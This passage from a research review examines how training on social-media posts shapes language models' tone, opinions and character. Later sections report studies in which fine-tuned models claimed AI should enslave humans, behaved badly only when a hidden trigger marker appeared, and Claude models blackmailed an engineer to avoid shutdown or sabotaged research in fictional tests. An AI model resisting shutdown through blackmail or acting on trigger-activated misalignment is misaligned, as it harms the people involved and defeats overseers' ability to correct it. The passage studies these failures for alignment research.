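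The other chatbots had no jump comparable to Llama's. After training on short, popular posts, psychopathy scores were 1.1 for the larger Qwen2.5, 12.2 for the smaller one and 2.1 for Qwen3. Qwen3 had started at 21.5, and its score fell sharply whether the X posts it was trained on were popular or not. The effect on agreeableness was modest but more consistent. In all four models, short, popular posts led to lower agreeableness than long, unpopular ones, by 11 points in Llama and by 2 to 3 points in the others.

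Even a reliable score on TRAIT, the personality test, would need careful interpretation. In the test, the model reads a description of a situation and picks a response from a list. Xing and colleagues argue that this is better than asking a model to describe itself, because it tests decisions in concrete situations. But a model that picks the ruthless option on a test may still be courteous in conversation, and the study didn't measure traits in ordinary conversations. The same training made Llama more likely to answer reasoning questions without thinking them through, which may also explain some of the changes in its personality answers.

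The researchers call the damage persistent, and it was for the abilities they tried to repair. They increased the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, and in separate runs tried more training on web text or on the control posts. The instruction examples helped most, but the best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below on long documents, and their AdvBench risk remained 17.4 points higher. Prompting the model to correct its own reasoning didn't help, though corrections from a stronger model did. The researchers didn't run the personality test after any of these repairs, so it is unknown whether the psychopathy score would have fallen.

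The amount of damage also depends on the size of each training step. With steps a tenth as large, the model trained on short, popular posts scored 87.6 on long documents instead of 71.0. A company that updates its chatbot with new posts could therefore see much more or much less damage than occurred in this experiment.

### Why 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reason to include some of a hostile platform's posts in training rather than exclude them all. They trained small models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its lack of restraint. The 4chan share of the total ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

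They then had the models continue thousands of prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. Without any intervention, toxicity rose with 4chan's share up to 20%, as next-word training would lead one to expect. But the researchers also tried *steering*, the technique that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to make OLMo-3 ruder, and pushed the model away from toxic text instead. With steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text did best. The table gives its toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hateful statements about minority groups:

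| Intervention | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every intervention. When 4chan data made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

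Li and colleagues' explanation concerns the way a model stores concepts. It has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions of activity, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the *entanglement* of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of toxicity = max |v(toxicity) · v(other concept)|

Here each v is a direction of length 1, and the maximum runs over all other concepts. If toxicity overlaps with another concept by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the other concept's direction. That concept might be a useful one, such as a topic that often comes up in arguments. At an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. A model that has seen little toxic text is less likely to represent toxicity with a separate direction, so removing toxicity disrupts other concepts more.

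To test the idea, they trained a tiny model on artificial sequences and made one type rare. As they added more examples of that type, its entanglement fell. For the larger models, they relied on indirect evidence. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from a model's internal activity. On average, these were only about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, but the 4chan model also had more components where detection worked especially well. Those components matter more than the average because steering acts only on the 30 best.

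Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, a larger increase than the clean model's, which went from 2.60 to 2.88. But weak steering was enough to make the 4chan model less toxic than the strongly steered clean model (16.3 compared with 19.8), and its loss was also lower (2.65 compared with 2.88).

Most developers rely on fine-tuning and preference training, where the advantage was less consistent. The two models differed by less than two points after fine-tuning but by more than eleven after preference training. Similarly, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that pushing OLMo-3 toward evil or flattery became less effective only with preference training.

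These results suggest that training data alone does not set a model's persona. The model did pick up 4chan's tone, but training on the posts also made that tone easier for the developer to control. An operator who wanted a ruder chatbot could presumably use the same control to strengthen the tone.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments added the posts at different stages. Li and colleagues mixed 4chan text with a much larger amount of clean text from the start and did the corrective training afterward. Xing and colleagues trained finished assistants on only posts and then gave them a brief refresher. A company that keeps updating its chatbot with new posts is closer to the second case, unless it repeats the full post-training each time.

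*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that full post-training can remove much of pretraining's effect on a model's traits. The paper compared models pretrained on different kinds of text about AI, including some pretrained on extra stories of AI misbehaving. After post-training, most of the differences in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were gone. Psychopathy remained higher in some models, but the paper calls that result inconclusive.

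### Political lean

A model could lose a platform's tone in post-training but keep the platform's opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues tested whether models can pick up a political lean from their training text. They gave language models more next-word training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then had them respond to political statements. The models' answers generally shifted toward the lean of the text. Because the researchers chose the text, the experiment is good evidence that the text caused the shift. But the models came before today's chatbots and had no assistant training, which might have reduced the shift.

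A more recent paper, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), sampled the training text of three newer open model families and used language models to label its politics. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned clearly left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples, the ratio was about 6.3 to 1, so a chatbot's politics could also come from the text its developer selects for fine-tuning.

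They then compared the text with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For the text, they counted documents that supported or opposed each policy:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If 75 documents support a policy and 25 oppose it, the training text's stance is 0.5. The models' stances came from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 2,160 answers to each statement across different wordings. The stances of the models and the training text had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In Olmo 3, the correlation was already strong before any post-training.

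A high correlation between a model's opinions and its training text can't show that the opinions came from that text in particular, because the four pretraining collections were too similar, correlating with each other at 0.96 on average. If two collections correlate at 0.96, and a model correlates at 0.92 with the one it was trained on, it must also correlate at 0.77 or more with the other. Ceron and colleagues note that their results don't establish cause.

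The study also treats each collection as a whole, so it can't show what Reddit or X contributed.

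## Fine-tuning a model to speak as one online community

Pretraining data mixes so many sources that researchers can rarely tell what one forum contributed. To study a single community, they fine-tune a model on its posts and then check whether the model's output matches the members' writing style and opinions.

### From posts to a trained model

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, packaged the procedure as a set of reusable programs. The programs download the posts and comments of chosen subreddits and turn replies into training examples. In each example, the system prompt names the community, the user's message contains the post and the comments leading up to the reply, and the target answer is the reply a member wrote. The programs set aside a tenth of the examples for checks during development and another tenth for a final test on threads the model hasn't seen.

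Adjusting every weight in a model is expensive, so they train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights alone. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, then:

adapted W = W + (α / r) × B × A

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α sets how strongly the adapter affects the model. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. *RedditPersona* uses r = 16, so B and A for a table that size hold 131,072 weights together, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so an operator can switch communities by swapping adapters.

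Deciding who belongs to a community is hard because people post in several subreddits. Ghaffari and colleagues collected 16,061,338 comments from 112 subreddits related to urban well-being and built profiles of 301,429 users. They grouped the users in five ways: by subreddit, by overlap in the subreddits they used, by similarity in what they wrote, by a blend of overlap and similarity, and by who replied to whom. For each grouping, they trained one adapter for Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, on the ten largest groups.

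### Recognizable or realistic

To measure how recognizable the replies were, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a reply's words which of the ten groups the model was imitating. Guessing would score about 0.1. To measure how realistic the replies were, they used MAUVE, which scores the similarity between a set of generated replies and a set of real ones from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more similar.

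| Training | Recognizable as its group | Similar to real replies overall |
|---|---|---|
| By subreddit | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| By shared subreddits | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| By a blend of overlap and similarity | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| By who replied to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| By similar writing | 0.132 | 0.205 |
| All groups together, no label | n/a | 0.239 |
| None | n/a | 0.025 |

The two rankings of the five groupings are exact opposites. The adapters may be exaggerating whatever sets each subreddit apart, which would make their output easy to recognize but not much like the subreddit's own writing. Five adapters for one small model are too little evidence to establish that this is the reason.

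The recognizability score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier learned from generated replies, so the score shows that the ten sets of replies differ from each other, not that they resemble the ten real groups. Topic also helps the classifier tell the sets apart, since a reply in a thread about rent will probably mention rent whoever writes it.

Much of what the adapters learned was how people write on Reddit in general. *Perplexity*, a measure based on the training loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It fell from 58.0 for the original model to 45.1 with training on all the groups together and to 38.3 with training by subreddit, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without any community label. The gap in emotional tone between generated and real comments fell from 0.302 to 0.090 with the unlabeled training and to 0.067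 with training by subreddit, so most of that improvement also came without labels. Each adapter had its own test threads, so these splits are rough.

Training also made the replies more repetitive. In the original model's replies, 73% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 30% to 35% for the five adapters. Real comments may be repetitive too, but the comparison includes no figure for them. The adapters' replies were also slightly further in meaning from what the member had written. They scored 0.787 to 0.803 on a similarity measure, and the original model's scored 0.829.

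### Opinions as well as style

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model also learns what a community's members think. They collected 4.7 million tweets from users who followed Republican politicians but no Democratic ones, and the same number from users who followed Democratic politicians but no Republican ones. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2, an early base model, on each set.

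Each copy then completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored each completion as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The researchers used the average score as the copy's stance. For 30 public figures and social groups, they checked whether the copy with the higher average belonged to the party whose supporters rated that figure or group more warmly in a national survey. It did for 97.3% of the items, averaged over five runs.

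A much simpler method, searching the tweets for each name and averaging their sentiment, was right for 93.3% of the items, only about one item fewer than the fine-tuned copies. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right for 70%. And 65% to 70% of the generated tweets already appeared in the training data, so the copies were often repeating training data. The experiment did capture opinion, but only which side liked someone more.

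In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) studied six Twitter communities about dieting and body image, which they identified from who retweeted whom. For each community, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 on requests such as "What would you tweet?", with up to 10,000 real tweets as the answers. They added 52,000 general instruction examples so that the copies could still do other tasks. For comparison, they put 250 of the community's tweets into the prompt of a Llama 3 without this training. To guard against recitation, they discarded generated tweets that closely resembled real ones.

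The classifier used to recognize the six communities was trained on real tweets, which makes it a better test of resemblance than the one in *RedditPersona*. It scored 0.53 out of 1 at identifying the communities from the fine-tuned copies' tweets and 0.40 from the prompted model's. An expert on eating disorders on social media preferred the fine-tuned copy's tweet in 248 of 300 pairs. In most of the communities, the fine-tuned copies' tweets were also closer to the real ones in emotional tone and toxicity.

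The researchers then gave the copies a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The copy trained on a community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 for concern about weight and body shape, compared with 33.3 for the copy trained on keto dieters and 13.3 for the one trained on critics of diet culture. The community data consisted only of tweets, so the training affected more than how the copies tweeted. The differences between the copies are plausible, but the scores don't show whether the copies match their communities' attitudes, because the members never took the questionnaire.

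### Naming the community instead

A large model may already know a popular subreddit from pretraining, so naming the subreddit in the prompt could work as well as fine-tuning. He, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, using five political subreddits and three about diet. They gave GPT-4o batches of posts on the same topic from different subreddits and had it write questions, along with the answer each community would give. On marijuana use among young people, for example, GPT-4o wrote that r/Conservative was mainly concerned about harder drugs and r/Liberal about mental health. The researchers fine-tuned models on open-ended questions and tested them on multiple-choice ones.

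On political topics absent from the training examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose the community's answer 55.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 54.9% of the time when the prompt only named the subreddit. Doing both raised this to 60.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. With GPT-3.5, naming the subreddit did slightly better than fine-tuning, at 64.2% compared with 62.6%. The test measured opinion rather than writing style, because GPT-4o had reworded the members' views. GPT-4o also wrote both the training and the test questions, so the models may partly have learned GPT-4o's portrayal of each community.

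In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested prompting alone on a much larger set of communities. They collected 9,947 highly upvoted comments from 207 subreddits, responding to 2,166 news articles about the Covid-19 pandemic. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrote one comment for each post. In one condition, the models saw only the article. In another, they also saw the subreddit's name. In the last, they saw its description as well and had to reason about the community's values before commenting. GPT-5 labeled the tone of every comment, real or generated.

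In the table, an attitude match means the generated comment had the same attitude (positive, negative or neutral) as the community. A tone match means the generated comment's exact tone also appeared among the real comments on that post. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure comes first in each cell.

| Information given | Attitude match | Tone match | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% / 59% | 36% / 31% | 37% / 35% |
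| Article and name | 62% / 63% | 35% / 34% | 30% / 28% |
| Article, name and description, with reasoning | 60% / 62% | 31% / 31% | 22% / 23% |
| Real comments | n/a | n/a | 22% |

With the fullest prompt, both models were sarcastic almost exactly as often as real users, but often in the wrong places. They matched the tone of particular threads no better than when they saw only the article, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse.

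Even the most upvoted real comment on a post matched the community's attitude only 68% of the time, so a model that matches it 63% of the time has little room to improve. The gap is clearer on a finer measure, which ranks the posts by how favorably each community reacted. The models' rankings had a correlation of at most 0.34 with the real ranking, while rankings based on the top real comments reached 0.57.

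Wen and colleagues also found that context improved tone matching in some communities and worsened it in others. With the fullest prompt instead of the barest, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched tone better in 71 subreddits and worse in 103, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did better in 88 and worse in 88. But the average subreddit had only about 11 posts, so chance could account for many of these changes.

How much a community's name matters can also depend on how the model was trained. For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) assembled over a million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. In each pair, the later comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one, despite having had less time to collect them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the comments with more upvotes, with and without the subreddit's name. When GPT-4 judged which version's answers would get more upvotes, it chose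 the one with the name only 50% to 55% of the time, depending on the subject.

They then trained on the pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(winner) / p₀(winner)) − log(p(loser) / p₀(loser))])

Here p is the probability the model gives to a comment, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its earlier probabilities. The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. After this training, the version with the subreddit's name won 55% to 62% of comparisons with the version without it. Giving it the name of a random subreddit made its answers worse. Human raters also preferred the version with the name, though less clearly, by 46.5% to 37.1%, and the rest were ties.

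The name therefore made more difference once the model learned from votes. That makes sense if members of subreddits on the same subject write similar comments but upvote different ones.

### What gives the imitation away

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard, testing whether a classifier could tell generated replies from human ones. They had nine open models imitate particular users on X, Bluesky and r/politics. When the prompt contained only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

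Adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning as well made instruction-tuned models in particular harder to detect, but it made some base models easier to detect. Even after all these improvements, the classifier was right 70% to 80% of the time. Differences in length may have helped it, because the prompts asked for one-sentence replies, while people write as much as they like.

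Fine-tuning looks more useful in other experiments. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 political replies from X in each of two languages. A classifier scored 0.80 at recognizing English replies from the original model but only 0.64 at recognizing those from the fine-tuned one. *When Detection Fails* (2025) similarly reports that tweets from fine-tuned models differed less from human tweets on almost all the linguistic features tested.

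These results conflict less than they seem to. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning last, when the prompt already held the user's replies and related posts, so fine-tuning had less to add. Qwen3 8B is also a chat model, the kind that gained most from fine-tuning in their experiment.

Some differences were easier to remove than others. On X, hashtags and emoji were among the strongest clues at first but mattered much less in the best versions. Toxicity and emotion remained useful clues, and average word length became the most important. A clue can become more important simply because others have weakened, so this doesn't mean the models' word lengths got worse.

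A model can also match a community's tone without matching what its members would say. Pagan and colleagues had the models write 20 candidate replies to each post. On Reddit, choosing the candidate closest in meaning to the user's real reply gave a median similarity of 0.36, while choosing the most human-looking one gave 0.19. The two methods picked the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. *RedditPersona*'s adapters similarly became more like Reddit in tone while moving slightly away from what members had said. The problem may be worse in languages where models have little data. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), which covers English, German and Luxembourgish, describes such models copying the style of users' speech without its meaning.

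Classifiers detect generated text better than readers do, though. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people saw real Reddit conversations next to generated ones of the same length and structure. Pagan and colleagues cite it as evidence that such text can pass for human, and suggest that readers notice whether a conversation is plausible but miss subtler differences in emotion and structure. A chatbot could therefore seem like a fellow user to people on a platform long before its writing statistically matched theirs.

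### Disagreement within the community

A model can match a community's average view while losing the disagreement among its members. One warning sign is a narrower range of tones. Wen and colleagues found 206 distinct tones among the most upvoted real comments on each post, but only 112 to 139 in similarly sized sets of generated comments. The full set of real comments had 328 tones, though it was more than four times as large.

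In principle, fine-tuning on posts shouldn't cause this, because next-word training pushes a model toward the forum's actual rates. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reasoning, finding that fine-tuning on examples can make an overly uniform model more varied or an overly varied one less so.

Training on votes is different. In the ideal case, it produces these probabilities:

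p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose 60% of a forum's members give one answer and 40% give another, and the model starts out doing the same. If training on the forum's votes assigns a reward of 1 to the majority's answer and 0 to the minority's, and β is 0.5, the majority's answer has a weight of 0.6 × e² ≈ 4.43, while the minority's stays at 0.4. The model then gives the majority's answer about 92% of the time, compared with 60% among the members.

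Fine-tuning on examples can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought models' survey answers closer to those of the cultures they represented, but concentrated them on one or two options. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), the most accurate model after fine-tuning on an international values survey reproduced only half of the spread in human answers. On one question, a model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a 10-point scale. General post-training had already removed half of the spread, so a model may already be too uniform before it is fine-tuned on a community's posts. These experiments concern countries, and results for forums could differ.

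The usual tests of community models can easily miss a loss of disagreement within the community. He et al. compared the most common of a model's 20 answers with a single correct answer for the whole subreddit. Kumar et al. had only vote totals, which don't show how members divided. Even *CommunityLM*'s averages hide disagreement that its models had kept. When completing "Dr. Fauci is a", its Republican model gave "liar" a probability of 2.96% and "hero" 2.13%.

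### Convergence or trained imitation

Vocabulary, topic and broad positions on survey questions transfer well, and a model can often reproduce those positions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brings the overall mix of emotions closer to the community's, but toxicity and emotion still help distinguish the model's writing from that of real members. The community's variety and internal disagreement are the easiest to lose.

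Humor is harder to judge because these experiments didn't score it separately. Sarcasm is the nearest substitute, and the evidence on sarcasm comes from prompting. Park and colleagues built classifiers that compare Reddit comments for humor and sarcasm, and researchers could also run these classifiers on generated replies.

Most of these models meet the definition of convergence, since they resemble the community more than the original model did, but their developers trained them to do so. *RedditPersona* puts the community's label in the system prompt, which makes the style more like a setting that an operator turns on than a lasting persona. The results show that a model can learn to imitate a community with fairly little data and computing time. Münker and colleagues needed 5,000 replies and about 100 minutes on one graphics card for each language. A chatbot may therefore sound like its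 platform because its developer trained it to.

To show that a model naturally takes on a community's manner, researchers would have to train copies of it on different communities' posts without asking them to imitate those communities, then ask the copies ordinary questions with no community named. The Brain Rot study came close, but all its posts came from X. The eating disorder questionnaire did compare communities, and it tested the models on something other than writing tweets, but its questions were about weight and eating, the subjects of the training tweets. A copy that had picked up its community's general manner would also answer differently from the other copies when asked for help with a cover letter.

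## Whether a learned style changes the model's character

A model fine-tuned on a forum's insults will probably write insults when it continues a thread from that forum. It is harder to predict whether it will also be contemptuous toward someone who wants help with a cover letter. It may have learned only how people write in those threads, or it may now write as the kind of person who posts there, whatever the subject.

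### Guessing who is writing

If a model predicts forum comments by simulating the people who write them, as Marks and colleagues suggest, it first has to work out who is writing. On this view, it infers what kind of author produced the text so far and continues as that author would. In symbols:

p(reply | text) = Σ p(reply | text, author) · p(author | text)

The sum runs over kinds of author. The first factor is the chance that a given kind of author would write this reply, and the second is the weight the model gives that kind of author after the text so far. The formula describes a model that behaves as if it were guessing what kind of author is writing, though no programmer sets these weights.

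Suppose there are only two kinds of author, hostile and civil, and the hostile one starts with a weight of 2%. A developer then fine-tunes the model on posts that a hostile author is three times as likely to write as a civil one. If the model updated its guess perfectly, each post would triple the odds, so three posts would take them from 2:98 to 54:98, a weight of about 36%. (Real fine-tuning makes many small adjustments and needs far more than three examples.)

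Now someone asks for help with a cover letter. Say the hostile author answers such requests with contempt half the time and the civil author 1% of the time. The chance of a contemptuous reply is then:

before: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2%

after: 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.01 ≈ 19%

None of the training posts mentioned cover letters. The model became ruder about them because its guess about the author changed.

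One of the example's two assumptions is that hostile people write in a different style from civil ones. On some forums, bullies and the most patient helpers swear equally often, so heavy swearing in a post doesn't show which of them wrote it, and a model could learn to swear without becoming crueler.

It also assumes that the hostile author gains weight in every context. The model could instead learn that hostile authors are common in forum threads and rare elsewhere. The weight would then be 36% when the input looks like a thread and stay at 2% for a cover letter. The training posts contain no cover letters, so both lessons fit them equally well, and only experiments can show which one models tend to learn.

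### When narrow training spreads

The best-known evidence for a general change comes from training on code rather than social media. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored. On eight questions selected for the main test, about 20% of its answers were malicious or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

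In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples stayed well behaved, so the code alone can't explain the change. The author account can explain it, because someone who secretly adds a vulnerability to a stranger's program is probably malicious or at least careless, while someone who writes one for a class is being helpful.

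The persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about the assistant's character, leads to the same conclusion. It also implies that *RedditPersona*'s adapters should have changed the model's general character relatively little, because the system prompt named a community and a rude reply complied with that instruction. The same replies without that instruction would be stronger evidence that the assistant itself is rude.

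### What changes inside the model

Two studies from 2025 looked for the inferred author in the model's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. They used a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features and looked for the ones that had grown stronger. They named the feature most closely tied to the misbehavior the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misbehavior, and weakening it in the misbehaving models reduced the misbehavior.

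This fits the author account well, since training on bad advice had strengthened the model's existing representation of a kind of speaker. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred good examples was also enough to restore normal behavior, even though the bad advice had affected a wide range of answers.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and four co-authors, used directions in a model's activity like those that Moskvoretskii and colleagues later traced through pretraining. The team built directions for evil, flattery and making things up, then fine-tuned two small open chatbots on a range of flawed data. The further a model's activity moved along a direction, the more its answers showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Some data sets with no overtly evil content, such as wrong answers to math problems, also raised the evil score.

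They also found a way to estimate the shift before any training takes place:

expected shift = average of [activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer] · v

Here v is the trait's direction, and both answers respond to the same request. A developer could apply this to a platform's posts by treating the parent post as the request and a user's reply as the training answer. If the replies lay no further along the evil direction than the model's own answers, training on them would be less likely to make the model evil, even if they sounded crude.

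### Posts instead of insecure code

Ordinary posts are usually weaker evidence of bad character than sabotaged code is. *Extroversion or Introversion?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the platform case, which compared four ways of giving a chatbot a chosen personality: continued pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and a prompt. The personalities were Myers-Briggs types, which come from a popular but disputed scheme that sorts people by four either-or traits, such as extroversion or introversion.

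Continued pretraining on posts labeled with their writers' personality types, with 80,000 samples for each trait, barely changed the chatbots' answers to a 200-item questionnaire. Fine-tuning moved the target trait by about 15 percentage points in Llama 2 13B and 12 in Qwen 7B, while instructions in the user's message moved it by 22 in both. The researchers rank prompting first, followed by fine-tuning, preference training and continued pretraining.

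This is less reassuring about training on posts than it first appears, because the methods used very different text. One fine-tuning example is a question about whether the respondent would rather have many acquaintances or a few deep relationships, with an extrovert's answer. The questionnaire then includes almost the same question. The sample posts are about calorie counts, music from the 1930s and a misread username. Little in them separates extroverts from introverts, so a model that was excellent at guessing authors would still have learned almost nothing about extroversion.

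The continued pretraining had a weak effect even though it used about 80 times as many tokens per trait as the fine-tuning. Its much smaller training steps may have limited the effect. When Chen and colleagues used all the posts they had for three personality types, the effect grew only slightly.

The experiment therefore shows that posts don't change a chatbot's character much when they reveal little about their writers. A platform known for open hostility would be a tougher test. The Brain Rot study came closer to such a test, but its trait scores were too uneven to be conclusive.

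Chen and colleagues also tried to reverse the personalities by asking for the opposite trait in the user's message. Qwen switched to the opposite trait in 87.5% of cases when a system prompt had set the original one, and in 50% when fine-tuning had. Fine-tuning produced something closer to a lasting persona, although prompts had the larger immediate effect.

### Character that stays in its context

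Even the insecure-code models' character depended partly on context. In one version of the experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code when the request contained a particular marker and safe code otherwise. On the main questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it. Betley and colleagues also trained models to continue lists of numbers with ones that have sinister associations, such as 666. Those models misbehaved only when a question's format resembled that of the training examples.

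A platform's usernames, hashtags and slang could serve as markers too, provided the model also trains on plenty of civil text without them. If it trains only on posts, it is less likely to associate the hostility with those markers.

Good behavior can be just as tied to its context. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That training worked for chat but didn't carry over to situations where the model could act.

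The researchers then took chat exercises containing harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools were of no use for the requests, but mixing in these exercises still made the model improve faster on the fictional tests. Details that look irrelevant to a person can therefore affect how widely a model applies what it learns.

In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in situations that safety training didn't cover, a model falls back on the behavior its pretraining text suggests, which for an AI in a tense story may be that of a science-fiction villain. If they are right, a model pretrained heavily on one platform's text might seem polite in ordinary use but fall back on the platform's manners in situations its developer never trained for.

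Lindsey (2026), who worked on both persona vectors and the persona selection model, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from experience with Anthropic's own models, in a post about research plans, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But if deliberate attempts by people with full access to the model often fail to change its character broadly, a platform's posts probably won't routinely reshape a model's whole character.

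### Training that did carry over

Some of Anthropic's training did spread, and the comparison suggests why. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
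| The AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate, broader check for misbehavior. Training on the test-like scenarios had improved results on the tests without a matching improvement on such checks.

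The reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered most. Misbehavior was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of the character and values Claude should have. Many kinds of character might pass up a chance to blackmail someone, including one that never noticed the chance, but far fewer would explain why blackmail is wrong. On the author account, an answer that gives this explanation should therefore shift the model's estimate of the character more than an answer that only avoids blackmail.

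The same logic would apply to bad examples. A forum's long arguments about why certain people deserve contempt reveal much more about its members' values than its slang and running jokes do. Training on those arguments could therefore change a model's character more, even if their language were cleaner. None of these experiments trained a model on such arguments, so this remains a prediction.

Training on documents can also change a model's character, even when the documents contain no examples of an assistant answering anyone. Kutasov and colleagues further trained a base model to predict the next word in documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning,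 which strengthens the model's high-scoring answers.

Two differences may explain why this effect was stronger than the one from continued pretraining on personality-labeled posts. The documents described the character the assistant was supposed to have, whereas the posts were by unrelated people writing about everyday life. Anthropic's researchers also added the documents before the model had learned to be an assistant, while the posts were used to train finished chatbots.

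The text a model is trained on before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A platform's posts might similarly make one interpretation of the developer's examples more natural than another. Posts are far less direct, however, since most don't describe the assistant.

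### Telling a character from a voice

To test whether a learned style changes a model's character, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on a hostile platform's posts and another on equally long posts from a civil platform. They would then give both copies some requests that look like threads from the hostile platform, and others that involve cover letters, math homework and tasks in which the model acts on someone's behalf.

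Comparing raw rates of contempt across these settings would mislead, because even a hostile person is ruder in a flame war than over a cover letter. The author formula suggests a correction. In the two-author case, the change in the hostile author's weight in a given setting is:

change in weight = (contempt after training − contempt before) / (contempt as hostile author − contempt as civil author)

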